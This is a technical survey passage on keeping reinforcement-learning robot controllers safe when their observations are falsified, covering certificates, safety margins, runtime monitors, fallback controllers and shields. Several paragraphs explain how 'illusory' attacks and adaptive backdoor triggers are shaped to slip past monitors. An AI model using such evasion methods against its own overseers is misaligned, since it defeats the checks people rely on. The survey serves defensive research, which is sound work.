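Against TCRL, the attack seems to have failed altogether. It was meant to lower the reward, but it raised the car's reward on Run from 760 to 900 and added almost no cost. In all four tasks, the attacker would have come closer to its stated objective by leaving the observations alone, at least as measured by episode totals. Xu and colleagues attribute the higher reward to TCRL's cautious strategy, but a poor search by their attacker is at least as likely an explanation.

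The maximum-cost results are therefore more informative. Under that attack, adversarial training had a lower cost than TCRL in every task, as might be expected because it was trained on the same attack. TCRL's costs on the two Circle tasks and for the ball on Run were above 5, the budget in Liu and colleagues' experiments. TCRL was still far safer than ordinary training in all four tasks, but the results don't show that its critic found the true worst case.

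### What a safety certificate proves

A safety certificate puts an upper limit on harm, which testing with attacks cannot do, but many certificates concern reward instead. *CROP*, for example, certifies that a policy's action will stay the same when observation errors are within some radius, or that its total reward will stay above some level. A reward guarantee is little evidence of safety in a tempting problem. The car in the opening example gained reward under attack as its violations increased, so any guaranteed minimum reward would still have held.

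*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) derives a guaranteed lower bound on reward when an attacker alters the policy's observations, using a measure of reward that penalises variation between episodes. The policy adds random noise to each observation before acting on it, which partly hides the attacker's change. If the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 0.2, shifting one reading by 0.05 changes the action probabilities by at most 0.10 in total variation, however abruptly the network responds. The method calculates the lower bound on reward from this limit. The same approach could probably give an upper bound on cost, by treating cost as negative reward.

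The perturbation limit in that work covers the whole episode, so its $\varepsilon$ is not comparable with the one used elsewhere. Measured as a Euclidean length, a constant error of 0.05 in one reading over 300 steps adds up to $0.05\sqrt{300}$, or about 0.87. A certificate for a total of 0.05 would cover a constant error of only about 0.003 per step. In the experiments, training for more caution raised the guaranteed minimum at first, but too much caution lowered it.

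In *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks*, Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik (2024) certify safety separately from reward. They argue that safety depends on the true state, such as a car's distance from an obstacle, and can't be defined on the pixels a policy receives. Their method assumes that the system is deterministic, so each action has exactly one result. It also assumes that the true state is known during training, which lets a network learn to predict that state from its inputs.

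In a deterministic system with a few possible actions, a safety certificate can follow every future that the attacker could create:

1. Start from a known true state and find every action the policy could take on an observation within $\varepsilon$.
2. Calculate the next true state for each action. If any of them is unsafe, stop without a certificate.
3. Repeat from each new state up to a chosen number of steps.

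If the search finishes, no allowed sequence of errors can cause a violation from that starting state within that time. If the method overestimates the set of possible actions, it may fail to certify a safe policy, but it can't certify an unsafe one.

For example, suppose a robot can raise its speed by 0.02, hold it or lower it by 0.02. It speeds up if its sensor reads below 1.40 and slows down if the sensor reads above 1.44. It starts at 1.42 under a limit of 1.5, and the sensor can be wrong by up to 0.05. An attacker can make the robot speed up only while its true speed is below 1.45, so it never goes above 1.46. It can reach only the speeds 1.38, 1.40, 1.42, 1.44 and 1.46. Every action it can be made to take at these speeds leads to one of the same five, so it stays under the limit however long it runs.

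With errors of up to 0.11, the attacker can keep the robot accelerating until it reaches 1.52 on the fifth step. A certificate that covers only the first four steps would still be valid, so a certificate is of little use unless it states how many steps it covers.

With three possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are about 3.5 billion action sequences to search. If the attacker can influence the action at only five of those steps, with two choices each time, there are 32. A policy that rarely changes its action when observations shift by up to $\varepsilon$ is therefore easier to certify and harder to attack. Wu and colleagues report that adversarial training improved certified safety in their framework and kept reward high when there were no attacks.

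Such a certificate is stricter than a cost budget, because a single possible violation rules it out. A policy that always incurs a cost of 3 under a budget of 5 could never receive one. The certificate also applies only to the model of the system. If a real robot's wheels slip or its mass is wrong in the model, the true state can leave the set that the search examined. Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik, in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, train controllers specifically to pass formal verification, but their guarantee also applies to a neural-network model of the system.

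### A buffer before the limit

A designer can add a safety margin without an attacker, a special critic or a proof. The two obvious ways are to lower the cost budget and to count violations before the robot reaches the real limit.

Lowering the budget may achieve very little. The fragile policy that holds 1.48 in the speed-limit example would satisfy even a budget of 0.

A buffer increases the policy's distance from danger. If training counted any value above 1.45 as a violation, instead of 1.5, the same policy would settle at about 1.43, as it would with adversarial training. It could then tolerate a reading up to 0.07 too low without going above 1.5.

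The buffer often has to be larger than the error in any one reading, because errors can combine. Suppose a robot travels at 1 m/s and can brake at 1 m/s², so it needs 50 cm to stop. If its sensor shows 0.9 m/s, the robot will allow only about 40 cm. If it also overestimates the distance to an obstacle by 10 cm, it will overshoot its intended stopping point by almost 20 cm. The calculation is harder with camera images, because a change in pixel values doesn't correspond to a fixed distance.

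Fan and colleagues provide experimental evidence for margins by attacking cars trained with FOCOPS on the Run task. These cars drove more slowly than the undefended PPO-Lagrangian car and earned rewards of 721 to 794 without an attack, compared with 853. The demonstration-based attack caused them no cost at radii up to 0.10, even with access to the policies' gradients. At 0.10, the version without gradient access caused the undefended car a cost of 58.5. At 0.20, the FOCOPS cars had costs of 29 to 68, and the undefended car had a cost of 257.

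These results are roughly what we would expect if the cars kept a margin below the speed limit. If reward is proportional to speed and the undefended car drives close to the limit of 1.5, the FOCOPS cars drive at about 1.27 to 1.40. Their margins would then be 0.10 to 0.23, enough to absorb a speed error of 0.10 but not always one of 0.20. Errors in the other readings could explain why even the safest of these cars had some violations at the larger radius.

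The loss of 7% to 15% in clean reward is similar to the 10% to 11% that the car lost on Run with adversarial training in Liu and colleagues' experiments. A plain margin may therefore be a good trade-off when the danger depends on a single measured quantity, such as speed. Choosing the right margin by hand is harder on tasks like Circle, where position, direction and speed all affect how close the robot comes to a boundary.

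The zero costs don't prove that the margin was large enough. Fan and colleagues don't report critic-based attacks on their FOCOPS cars, and such attacks took Liu and colleagues' FOCOPS cars far over the cost limit on Run at a radius of only 0.05, though those were different policies and some may have driven closer to the speed limit. The training method also differs from that of the undefended car, so speed may not be the only cause of the improvement. A cleaner experiment would train PPO-Lagrangian cars with the speed limit set at 1.5, 1.45, 1.4 and 1.3, then run the maximum-cost and maximum-reward attacks on each and count violations of the original limit.

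## Detecting untrustworthy observations while the policy runs

A safety margin protects a robot only from errors up to the size its designer allowed for. A runtime monitor checks the observations while the policy runs and raises an alarm when they seem untrustworthy, so that a fallback controller can take over. Researchers usually call this out-of-distribution detection. Hodge and colleagues explain the need for it using the "operational design domain", the range of conditions for which the designers have argued that a system is safe. The argument no longer holds outside that range, so the system needs to detect when it has left.

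### What a monitor can compare

The speed-limit example shows why this is difficult. The policy aims for a measured speed of 1.48 and closes a fifth of any gap at each step. Suppose its sensor suddenly starts reading 0.05 too low.

A monitor that compares each observation with the training data catches gross errors, such as a zero from a dead sensor. In the example, the reading drops to 1.43, but the policy then speeds the robot up until the reading looks normal again, which hides the error from the monitor. Ten steps later the sensor shows 1.475 while the robot travels at 1.525. The monitor can also raise an alarm when the sensors are accurate but the robot is somewhere unfamiliar.

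A monitor can instead predict each new observation from the previous one and the last action. It then detects the sudden drop from 1.48 to 1.43. After that, the readings change exactly as predicted, because a constant error cancels out of the difference between consecutive readings. For the same reason, the monitor can't detect a constant error that was present from the start. Random noise is much easier to detect, since it makes every reading jump. A slippery floor also causes prediction errors, so an alarm doesn't show whether the sensor or the dynamics changed.

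Comparing sensors with each other gives evidence of a constant error for as long as the error lasts. If the robot also calculates its speed from changes in its position, the two speeds will differ by 0.05. The comparison fails if fog degrades both sensors or if an attacker can change both readings, as in most of the attacks described earlier.

Finally, a monitor can compare a window of recent observations with windows from past episodes. This can detect a change in variability or rhythm that isn't visible in any single reading, but the window takes time to fill. The monitor can also miss drift. If the reading falls another 0.001 below the true speed at every step, it settles at 1.475 while the true speed keeps rising.

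### What the transition-estimation guarantee covers

*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector that checks transitions from one state to the next. Five neural networks learn to reconstruct each next state, given the state before it. They do this well for transitions that were common in training and badly for rare ones. The detector then runs in the training environment to collect a set of normal reconstruction errors, and the designer sets a threshold so that a chosen share $\delta$ of these errors fall below it. The detector raises an alarm when all five networks have errors at or above the threshold.

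Prashant and colleagues state that this guarantees a true-positive rate of $1-\delta$. With $\delta = 0.05$, the detector would catch at least 95% of abnormal transitions. But the calibration data contain only normal transitions, so they show only how often normal errors exceed the threshold. As printed, the threshold is the 5th percentile of those errors, so with a single network, about 95% of normal transitions would also raise an alarm.

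The guaranteed detection rate then follows if abnormal transitions have errors at least as large as normal ones, which is plausible, but the calibration can't confirm it. Even if it holds, the guarantee means little, because a detector that produced random scores would also catch 95% of abnormal transitions by flagging 95% of all transitions. Requiring all five networks to agree reduces false alarms but weakens the guarantee. If the networks' errors were independent, a random detector would flag $0.95^5$, or 77%, of both normal and abnormal transitions. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false-positive rate. The usual version of their calibration method would put the threshold at the 95th percentile, which limits the false-positive rate to 5% but doesn't guarantee any detection rate.

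Their experiments measured AUROC, the probability that an abnormal case gets a higher score than a normal one. AUROC is 0.5 for a random detector and 1 for a perfect one. Their detector averaged between 0.73 and 0.81 on four tasks when the changes were to physical settings, such as gravity and mass, or to the robot's actions. The experiments did not include sensor faults. AUROC also doesn't depend on the choice of threshold, so these figures don't show whether the guarantee holds.

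### DEEDEE's two statistics

Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, compare windows of ten observations using only two statistics per coordinate. One is the mean of the readings $x_1,\dots,x_{10}$. The other measures how closely the newest reading resembles the other nine:

$$k = 1.5\,\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{9}(x_{10}-x_i)^2\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ sets the sensitivity. The mean responds to a change of level, and $k$ to a change in the short-term pattern. An isolation forest, which scores a point by how easily random splits separate it from the rest, combines the two statistics for each coordinate. The detector then averages the scores over all coordinates, which dilutes a fault in a single sensor.

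In the speed example with $\sigma = 0.1$, $k$ falls from 1.5 to 0.16 when the sensor error begins. The mean falls by at most 0.022 over the next ten steps. After about 20 steps both statistics are almost normal again, so the detector has only a short time to detect the fault.

Aljaafari and colleagues tested DEEDEE on two simulated tasks, Cart-Pole and a robot arm called Reacher, with noise correlated from step to step. DEEDEE's AUROC averaged 0.86 over 12 tests in which the noise affected only the observations. DEXTER, an earlier method that uses 794 statistics per coordinate, averaged 0.81, and PEDM, which predicts transitions with an ensemble of neural networks, averaged 0.62. When the same kind of noise changed the dynamics instead, the averages were 0.79 for DEEDEE, 0.70 for DEXTER and 0.57 for PEDM. DEEDEE trained in about 2 seconds, compared with 20 minutes for DEXTER.

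In Aljaafari and colleagues' results, PEDM beat DEEDEE by 0.87 to 0.82 in one of the 12 observation tests, Reacher with strong noise, although they write that DEEDEE won all 12. PEDM also did better in a separate set of Reacher tests with altered actions, masses and forces, averaging 0.77 to DEEDEE's 0.69.

### Sensor faults and changed dynamics

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on nine faults in a simulated lunar lander. Each fault began at step 166 of a 500-step episode. The table shows the detector with the highest AUROC for each fault. The third column gives the average number of steps from the start of the fault to the detector's first alarm, counting episodes with no alarm as 334. The last column gives the share of normal steps the detector would flag if its threshold were low enough to catch 95% of faulty steps.

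| Fault | AUROC | Steps to first alarm | Normal steps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor: random noise | 0.999 | 0.1 | 0% |
| Sensor: readings drop to zero | 0.998 | 0.9 | 0% |
| Sensor: readings shuffled in time | 0.999 | 0 | 0% |
| Sensor: readings shifted and more variable | 0.997 | 0 | 0.6% |
| Sensor: delay | 0.697 | 323 | 85% |
| Actuator: stuck | 0.919 | 45 | 51% |
| Dynamics: movements scaled up | 0.927 | 297 | 17% |
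| Dynamics: movements scaled up gradually | 0.869 | 326 | 49% |
| Dynamics: scaled only after one action | 0.636 | 334 | 88% |

The test by Mittag and colleagues may make lasting sensor errors look easier to detect than they are. Four of the five sensor faults look almost trivial to detect, but the researchers added them to recordings of normal episodes, so the policy never acted on the false readings. In the speed example, editing a recording this way would leave the reading at 1.43 for the rest of the episode, whereas on a real robot the policy would bring it back to 1.48. The actuator and dynamics faults are more realistic in this respect because they acted on the live simulation. The sensor faults could also be large, shifting readings by up to two standard deviations, compared with a tenth of one for the speed error in the earlier example of units.

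The benchmark compares each detector score with one from a fault-free episode at the same time step, because many scores rise during an episode even when nothing is wrong. One detector had an AUROC of 0.90 when its scores were compared with those from earlier steps of the same episode, but only 0.54 at matched time steps. Most of its apparent ability to detect faults came from distinguishing late steps from early ones.

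### Predicting transitions backwards as well as forwards

Another study, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, asks whether a backward prediction helps. A forward model $q_f$ predicts the next state from the current state and action, and a reverse model $q_r$ predicts the current state from the next state and the same action. The detector compares their log-likelihoods:

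$$i_t=\log q_f(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)-\log q_r(s_t\mid s_{t+1},a_t).$$

A transition that is merely hard to predict should be hard in both directions, so taking the difference between the two directions should cancel that difficulty. The detector measures how far $i_t$ is from its normal value at that point in an episode, then averages the result over the last 20 steps.

Across six environments with ten trained policies each, this detector had an AUROC of 0.958, compared with 0.917 for PEDM. It scored each transition in 1.7 microseconds, about 127 times faster than PEDM. A version with only the forward model raised its first alarm 2.2 steps sooner, and its AUROC was 0.002 higher, though that difference could be chance. Mittag and colleagues therefore recommend the simpler version. The detector's advantage came instead from averaging over 20 steps, which added 0.040 to the AUROC, giving the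 models the action, which added 0.010, and calibrating separately for each time step, which added 0.009.

The 0.958 average covers three sensor faults and a stuck actuator, but no changes to the dynamics. On the lunar lander, the two-model detector scored 0.81 when the movements were scaled up and 0.72 when the scaling was gradual. It did better on the scaled version of another task, scoring 0.96. Sensor delay was still hard to detect, with an AUROC of about 0.68.

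In the lunar lander tests, shuffling some of the readings in time broke their usual relationship with the other coordinates. A detector that measures how far each observation is from the normal pattern of correlations still scored only 0.60 on this fault, while the two-model detector scored 0.96. The shuffled readings were apparently easier to recognise from their jumps than from their disagreement with other sensors. Comparing sensors would be more likely to work on a robot with two sensors for the same quantity.

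### The arithmetic of false alarms

AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds, but a working monitor has to use a single threshold. If each step of a normal episode has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a 300-step episode has no false alarms with probability $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%, so about 95% of normal episodes have at least one.

To keep that share down to 5%, the probability $p$ per step must satisfy

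$$1-(1-p)^{300}=0.05,$$

which gives $p \approx 0.017\%$, or one false alarm in about 5,850 steps. For a robot that takes ten steps a second, that is still one every ten minutes.

The detectors in the irreversibility study used thresholds that flagged about 5% of normal steps. This allows a fair comparison between detectors, but it would mean about 15 flagged steps in a normal 300-step episode. The study calibrated each threshold on 20 episodes of 500 or 1,000 steps, which is too little data to set a much higher threshold reliably. At a flagging rate of 0.017%, only about two or three of those steps would lie above the threshold.

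In practice, false alarms tend to cluster, so fewer normal episodes have one. If they come in runs of ten, a rate of 1% per step gives an average of 0.3 runs per 300-step episode, and about 26% of normal episodes have a false alarm. If false alarms are independent, requiring two in a row cuts the share from 95% to about 3%. But waiting for a second alarm slows detection. If a fault triggers an alarm on half of the steps, the first alarm comes after 2 steps on average, and the first pair after 6.

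Even a good monitor can produce mostly false alarms when faults are rare. Suppose one episode in 100 has a fault, and the monitor detects every fault but also raises a false alarm in 5% of normal episodes. In 10,000 episodes, there are 100 real alarms and 495 false ones, so about five out of six alarms are false.

### Detection delay

An average over all the steps after a fault can hide a detector's slow response. If a fault lasts 334 steps and a detector's scores are random for the first 30 and perfect afterwards, the detector's AUROC is about 0.955. This is almost the same as the 0.958 above, but a robot may already have crashed by step 30.

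In the benchmark, PEDM had the highest average AUROC, 0.874, but took an average of 272 steps to raise an alarm. A detector that uses summary statistics from a window had a slightly lower AUROC, 0.839, and took an average of 49 steps. Much of the difference in delay comes from the thresholds. PEDM's threshold was the highest score in held-out normal data, which keeps false alarms rare, while most of the other detectors used a lower percentile. When the lander's movements were scaled up, PEDM's scores usually rose but stayed below the threshold for most of the episode.

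A detection delay means little without the false-alarm rate, because any alarm after the fault begins counts as a detection. A detector that raised alarms at random on 5% of steps would have an average delay of about 19 steps. The two-model detector in the irreversibility study took 11 steps at the same false-alarm rate. Its false alarms probably cluster, so if they were its only alarms, its average delay would be longer than 19 steps.

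Eleven steps would also be too slow in the speed example, because by then the robot has nine violations and its limit for the whole episode is five.

### Attackers who try to avoid detection

A small perturbation takes longer to detect than a large one. Suppose a monitor averages the difference between two sensors, and each difference has independent random error. If a perturbation shifts the difference by one standard deviation of that error, the monitor needs about 13 readings for an even chance of detection with a false-alarm rate of 0.017%. If the shift is half as large, it needs about 51. Halving the perturbation therefore roughly quadruples the detection time, and the smaller perturbation may still push a policy that is close to its cost limit over it.

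An attacker can also shape the false observations to look normal. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, limit how much an attack may change the distribution of everything the policy observes and does in an episode:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\rho\,\|\,\rho_\nu\big)\le\eta,$$

where $\rho$ is the normal distribution of episodes, $\rho_\nu$ is the distribution under attack and $\eta$ is the attacker's limit. If $\eta$ is zero, no monitor that relies on the policy's observations and actions can do better than guessing, however sophisticated it is. A small $\eta$ is nearly as good for the attacker. With $\eta = 0.1$, a monitor that raises a false alarm in 3% of normal episodes can catch at most about 17% of attacked ones.

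An attack that is undetectable in this sense can still make a policy exceed its cost budget. For example, swapping the labels of the two-state robot from the formal model raises the cost to five times the budget.

In larger tasks, Franzmeyer and colleagues built a perfect illusion by choosing a plausible false starting state and simulating what the policy would observe from there. The policy controls an imaginary robot that behaves normally, while the real one does not. They also trained attacks with a small, nonzero $\eta$ and tested them on four simulated control tasks against a monitor that accumulates evidence from PEDM's scores over time and has a false-positive rate of 3%. The monitor detected ordinary attacks almost every time but rarely detected the trained illusory attacks. Ten human volunteers who watched videos of two of the tasks did not reliably distinguish the illusory attacks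 from normal behaviour either.

The attacker had adjusted $\eta$ to the monitor's sensitivity in each task, so the experiment tested the monitor against an adaptive opponent. The attacks were trained to lower reward, and the experiment did not measure cost. Staying hidden also made the attacks less damaging than ordinary attacks whose alarms nobody acted on.

*PolicyGuard* (2026) reports a better result for the defender, but for a different threat. It monitors policies with a backdoor, which behave badly when a hidden trigger pattern appears. The monitor still had an AUROC of 0.837 on the Atari game Breakout when an adaptive attacker designed the trigger to minimize the monitor's uncertainty. However, the defender had updated the monitor after the attacker chose the trigger, so an attacker who could respond to the update might do better. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*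 (2026) reports that its attack can evade two image-based detectors on three Atari games.

Watching for suspicious queries to the policy doesn't help against Fan and colleagues' demonstration-based attack, because the attacker searches only on its own models.

Rani and Franceschetti (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, show when one kind of detector can guarantee success. Their attacker replaces the sensor readings with a simulation based on its own model of the system. The detector averages the error in the policy's value estimates separately for each combination of state and action. Its guarantee requires

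$$\Phi_{\min} > 2(1+\gamma)\,e,$$

where $e$ is an upper limit on the error in the policy's learned values, and $\Phi_{\min}$ is the smallest distortion of the expected value that the attacker's model causes for any state and action. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $e = 0.5$, this distortion must be more than 1.99. The policy therefore has to know the system well compared with the attacker. The guarantee also assumes finite sets of states and actions, and holds only as the number of observations of each combination grows without limit. It gives no assurance that an alarm will come before a robot exceeds its cost budget.

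### Why watching the reward is not enough

A monitor that ignores the observations and raises an alarm when the reward falls would miss the many attacks that preserve or raise the reward. An alarm for unusually *high* reward might detect the attack on the car from the opening example, but it would be much less useful for the ant on Run, whose reward hardly changed under the maximum-cost attack.

The monitor may not even have the true reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues point out that an attacker who falsifies a system's observations can also manipulate any reward the system calculates from them. In the speed example, the reward is the sum of the speeds, and the faulty sensor reads 1.48 for almost the whole episode, so the calculated reward stays close to its usual 444 although the true reward is about 459. A cost calculated from the same sensor would be zero even though the robot broke the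 speed limit on nearly every step.

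## Switching to a conservative fallback controller

An alarm protects the robot only if a safer controller can take over in time. The usual design is the Simplex architecture, which combines a capable but unverified controller, a simple one that engineers trust, and a rule for switching between them. The architecture is more than twenty years old, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still bases its runtime protection on it.

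### The switching loop

With a constrained policy as the capable controller, each control step works like this:

1. The policy reads the observation and proposes an action.
2. A monitor checks the action, the observation or both.
3. If the check passes, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise the fallback controller chooses one.
4. While the fallback is in control, a separate test determines when the policy gets control back.

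The check in step 2 can test for danger or for bad data. A **danger trigger** predicts where the action would take the robot and switches if the fallback could not recover from there. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), for example, calculates every position a car could soon reach and switches if any of them overlaps an obstacle. A **distrust trigger** switches when the observations look unreliable, even if the robot's position appears safe.

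Simplex designs normally use danger triggers, which depend on an accurate state estimate. Suppose the robot from the speed-limit example switches to its fallback when its measured speed exceeds 1.49 m/s. If the sensor starts reading 0.05 m/s too low, the measured speed never rises above 1.48 m/s, so the fallback never starts, even though the robot soon breaks the limit. A fallback that held the measured speed at 1.40 m/s would have kept the robot under the limit, even with the faulty sensor.

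Traditionally, engineers verify the fallback and the switching rule before the robot runs. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replace the proof about the fallback with runtime checks, so the fallback can be a neural network too. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a system of this kind can always return to the last trajectory it found safe. But a runtime check that starts from a wrong state estimate can approve an unsafe trajectory.

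### How much time braking leaves

Suppose a robot is moving at 1.5 m/s, 0.30 m from a boundary, and can brake at 5 m/s². Its stopping distance is

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{1.5^2}{2\times 5} = 0.225\ \text{m}.$$

That leaves 0.075 m, which the robot covers in 0.05 s, or one control step if it acts 20 times a second. In that time, the monitor has to detect the fault, the software has to switch to the fallback controller, and the brakes have to reach full force.

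The two-model detector that Mittag and colleagues tested took 11 steps on average to raise an alarm. At 20 steps a second that is 0.55 s, in which this robot travels 0.825 m. It needs another 0.225 m to brake, so a fault would have to begin at least 1.05 m from the boundary for the robot to stop in time. With the same delay, the robot could stop within 0.30 m only if it drove no faster than 0.5 m/s near hazards, covering 0.275 m before the alarm and 0.025 m while braking.

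As in the earlier braking example, the robot brakes too late when its speed reading is too low. With a reading 10% too low, this robot would stop almost 6 cm past the boundary.

### A Simplex controller on a real robot

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, tested a danger trigger on a wheeled delivery robot that had to stay within 1 m of a planned path. The fallbacks were a slower and a faster version of a simple path follower. Before the tests, they calculated the positions and headings from which each version could bring the robot back to the path without exceeding the 1 m limit. At each 0.05 s step, the software predicted the robot's next state and switched to a fallback if neither version could recover from that state.

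They first simulated the robot with the same equations that they had used to calculate the safe states, and reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds. Looking one step ahead was enough to keep the robot within 1 m in all 4,000 runs. They then injected faults on the physical robot as it drove in circles, and varied how far ahead the software predicted. This table combines their results for three curvatures and three choices of fallback:

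| Look-ahead | Interventions | Violations | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.4 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.3 m |
| 0.50 s | 129 | 3 | 1.1 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.7 m |

A look-ahead that was always safe in the matched simulation failed in more than half of the interventions on the real robot. Its equations left out wheel slip, motor delays and acceleration limits. The braking example similarly assumes that the brakes work at full force immediately. If they took another 0.1 s to respond, the robot would travel 0.15 m further, twice the distance it has to spare.

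With a single fallback available, switching earlier shortened the interventions from an average of 8.9 s at the shortest look-ahead to about 3.5 s at the two longest, because the robot had less far to return. All three violations at 0.50 s occurred when both fallbacks were available. Jäger and colleagues trace violations in this set-up to switching straight to the faster fallback. More fallbacks can therefore make a robot less safe if the rule for choosing between them relies on an inaccurate model.

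In a more realistic test, the main controller was a neural network trained to imitate a human driver. Over three runs on an urban track, the fallback intervened once per run for at most 1.05 s, and the robot stayed within 0.41 m of its path. The test included no runs without the fallback, so it is unclear whether these interventions prevented any violations.

The injected faults affected the main controller but not the sensors, so the experiment does not test false observations. The switching rule also used the robot's own position estimate. If that estimate had been wrong by 0.4 m, a robot that appeared to be 0.7 m from its path could have been 1.1 m away.

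### When the fallback shares the policy's sensors

In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) trained the fallback as well as the main policy. A safety critic, first trained on recorded violations, estimates the discounted probability that an action will lead to a violation. If the estimate for the main policy's action exceeds a threshold, a recovery policy acts instead. The recovery policy is trained only to lower that probability.

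"Recovery RL: Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Recovery Zones" tested its method on a surgical robot arm that had to come within 2 mm of a target without touching any obstacles. During training, the method achieved about three times as many successes per violation as the next best method. In most of the paper's tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when violations occurred, so either the trigger had fired too late or the recovery policy had not learned how to escape.

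The main policy, safety critic and recovery policy for the arm all used the same overhead image. If glare hid an obstacle, the critic could rate a dangerous action as safe, and the recovery policy could steer into the obstacle too. The experiments did not test this kind of error.

Comparing independent sensors can reveal a constant error, and the fallback doesn't have to identify which sensor is wrong. If the robot in the speed example has two speed estimates, the fallback can use the higher one, which is safe as long as at least one of them isn't too low.

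Another remedy is to switch unless the fallback could recover from every state consistent with the readings. Suppose the robot in the braking example knows its distance to within 0.05 m and its speed to within 0.1 m/s. When it reads 0.30 m and 1.5 m/s, the true values could be 0.25 m and 1.6 m/s. In that case it needs 0.256 m to stop, so it is already too late to switch. To allow 0.05 s for switching, the robot has to start the switch when the measured distance is about 0.39 m. The filter that kept Cosner and colleagues' Segway behind its boundary allowed for estimation errors in a similar way. This remedy works only while the errors stay within the assumed limits.

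The fallback can also work without the doubtful sensor. A wheeled robot can brake to a stop without a camera or a position estimate. Hovering is harder, because a drone without a position estimate can't detect drift towards a wall. The fallback needs less information than the policy, but the switching rule still has to start it from a state where it will work.

### Shields that block actions

A shield leaves the policy in control, but when the policy selects an action that the shield classifies as unsafe, the shield substitutes an allowed one.

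*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) describes a shield for robots whose transition probabilities are unknown. The researchers estimate a range for each probability from sampled transitions, then restrict the policy so that the chance of breaking a safety rule stays below a chosen limit for every set of probabilities within those ranges. The guarantee holds with high confidence over the sampled data.

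This robustness does not extend to observation error. The shield uses a simplified description of the true state that omits irrelevant details but contains no errors. In the two-state example, a shield might allow the robot to go in state A and block it in state B. If an adversary always reports A, the shield will let the robot go in B too.

Two other shields address the opposite problem, in which the dynamics are known but perception is unreliable. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie et al., 2025) replaces a camera network's single state estimate with a set of possible states. It uses conformal prediction, which calibrates the network on labelled examples so that the set contains the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The shield allows an action only if it is safe in every state in the set.

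In a simulated task where a small robot stands in for a taxiing aircraft, the new shield generally led to fewer failures than an older one that treated camera readings as correct. But larger sets often left no allowed action, so the robot became "stuck". At the 95% setting, the new shield could complete more runs than the older one, but at 99% and above it completed fewer because the robot was stuck so often. The calibration images came from random positions on the taxiway, whereas a shielded robot visits some positions more than others, so the 95% figure may not hold while the robot is driving. Scarbro and colleagues leave a proof of overall safety for future work.

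*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) uses the history of observations as well as the latest one. It estimates a range for the probability of each observation in each state and tracks every belief consistent with those ranges.

In their worked example, the probability of state 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6 before a new observation. That observation has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of state 1 is between

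$$\frac{0.4\times0.7}{0.4\times0.7+0.6\times0.4}\approx 0.54 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{0.6\times0.9}{0.6\times0.9+0.4\times0.2}\approx 0.87.$$

If an action is safe only in state 1 and the shield requires 60% confidence, the shield blocks the action. A shield that used the middle of each range would calculate 73% confidence and allow it.

They compared several shields on another version of the taxiing task, with 200 simulated runs of 20 steps each. Each row uses the confidence threshold that gave that shield the fewest failures:

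| Shield | Failed | Stuck | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest observation only | 8.5% | 91.5% | 0% |
| Single belief from the history | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| Sample of the possible beliefs | 26.5% | 26.5% | 47% |
| Bounds on all possible beliefs | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |

The shield with the lowest failure rate never completed a run. The shield that bounded all possible beliefs was a better compromise, but a quarter of its runs still failed, and it was too slow to use on the two largest of the four tasks. In a grid task where 50 states produced only three different observations, it failed in 6% of runs, compared with 16% for the single-belief shield, but it got stuck in 80% of runs, compared with 52%.

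The formal guarantee weakens over long runs because it allows a small chance of an unsafe action at each step. A threshold of 95% guarantees only a $0.95^{20}$ chance, or 36%, of staying safe for 20 steps. The guarantee also requires the true error rates to lie within the estimated ranges, and a lasting fault can push them outside. Suppose a robot stays in one of two states, equally likely at first, and its camera is normally wrong 10% of the time, independently at each step. After three matching reports, the shield assigns a 99.9% probability to the reported state. A camera stuck on the wrong answer would produce the same three reports, so the shield would assign that probability to the wrong state.

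A stuck shield also does not determine what the robot should do next. In the experiments, the run ended at that point, but a moving robot still needs an action, so a shield that can become stuck needs its own fallback.

### Keeping an escape route

Stopping can be unsafe. A drone that lands as soon as its camera fails might come down on a busy road, and a car that brakes might be hit from behind. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) therefore plan the fallback before anything goes wrong. Their method is a form of model predictive control (MPC), in which a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again.

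At every step, the controller makes two plans with the same first action. The normal plan uses a camera to pursue the task. The escape plan can use only backup measurements, such as speed from wheel encoders, and must end in a recovery set, a group of states where the robot can remain safely without the camera. If the monitor raises an alarm, the robot follows the escape plan from the previous step. The controller can't choose an action that has no escape plan, even when the camera is working.

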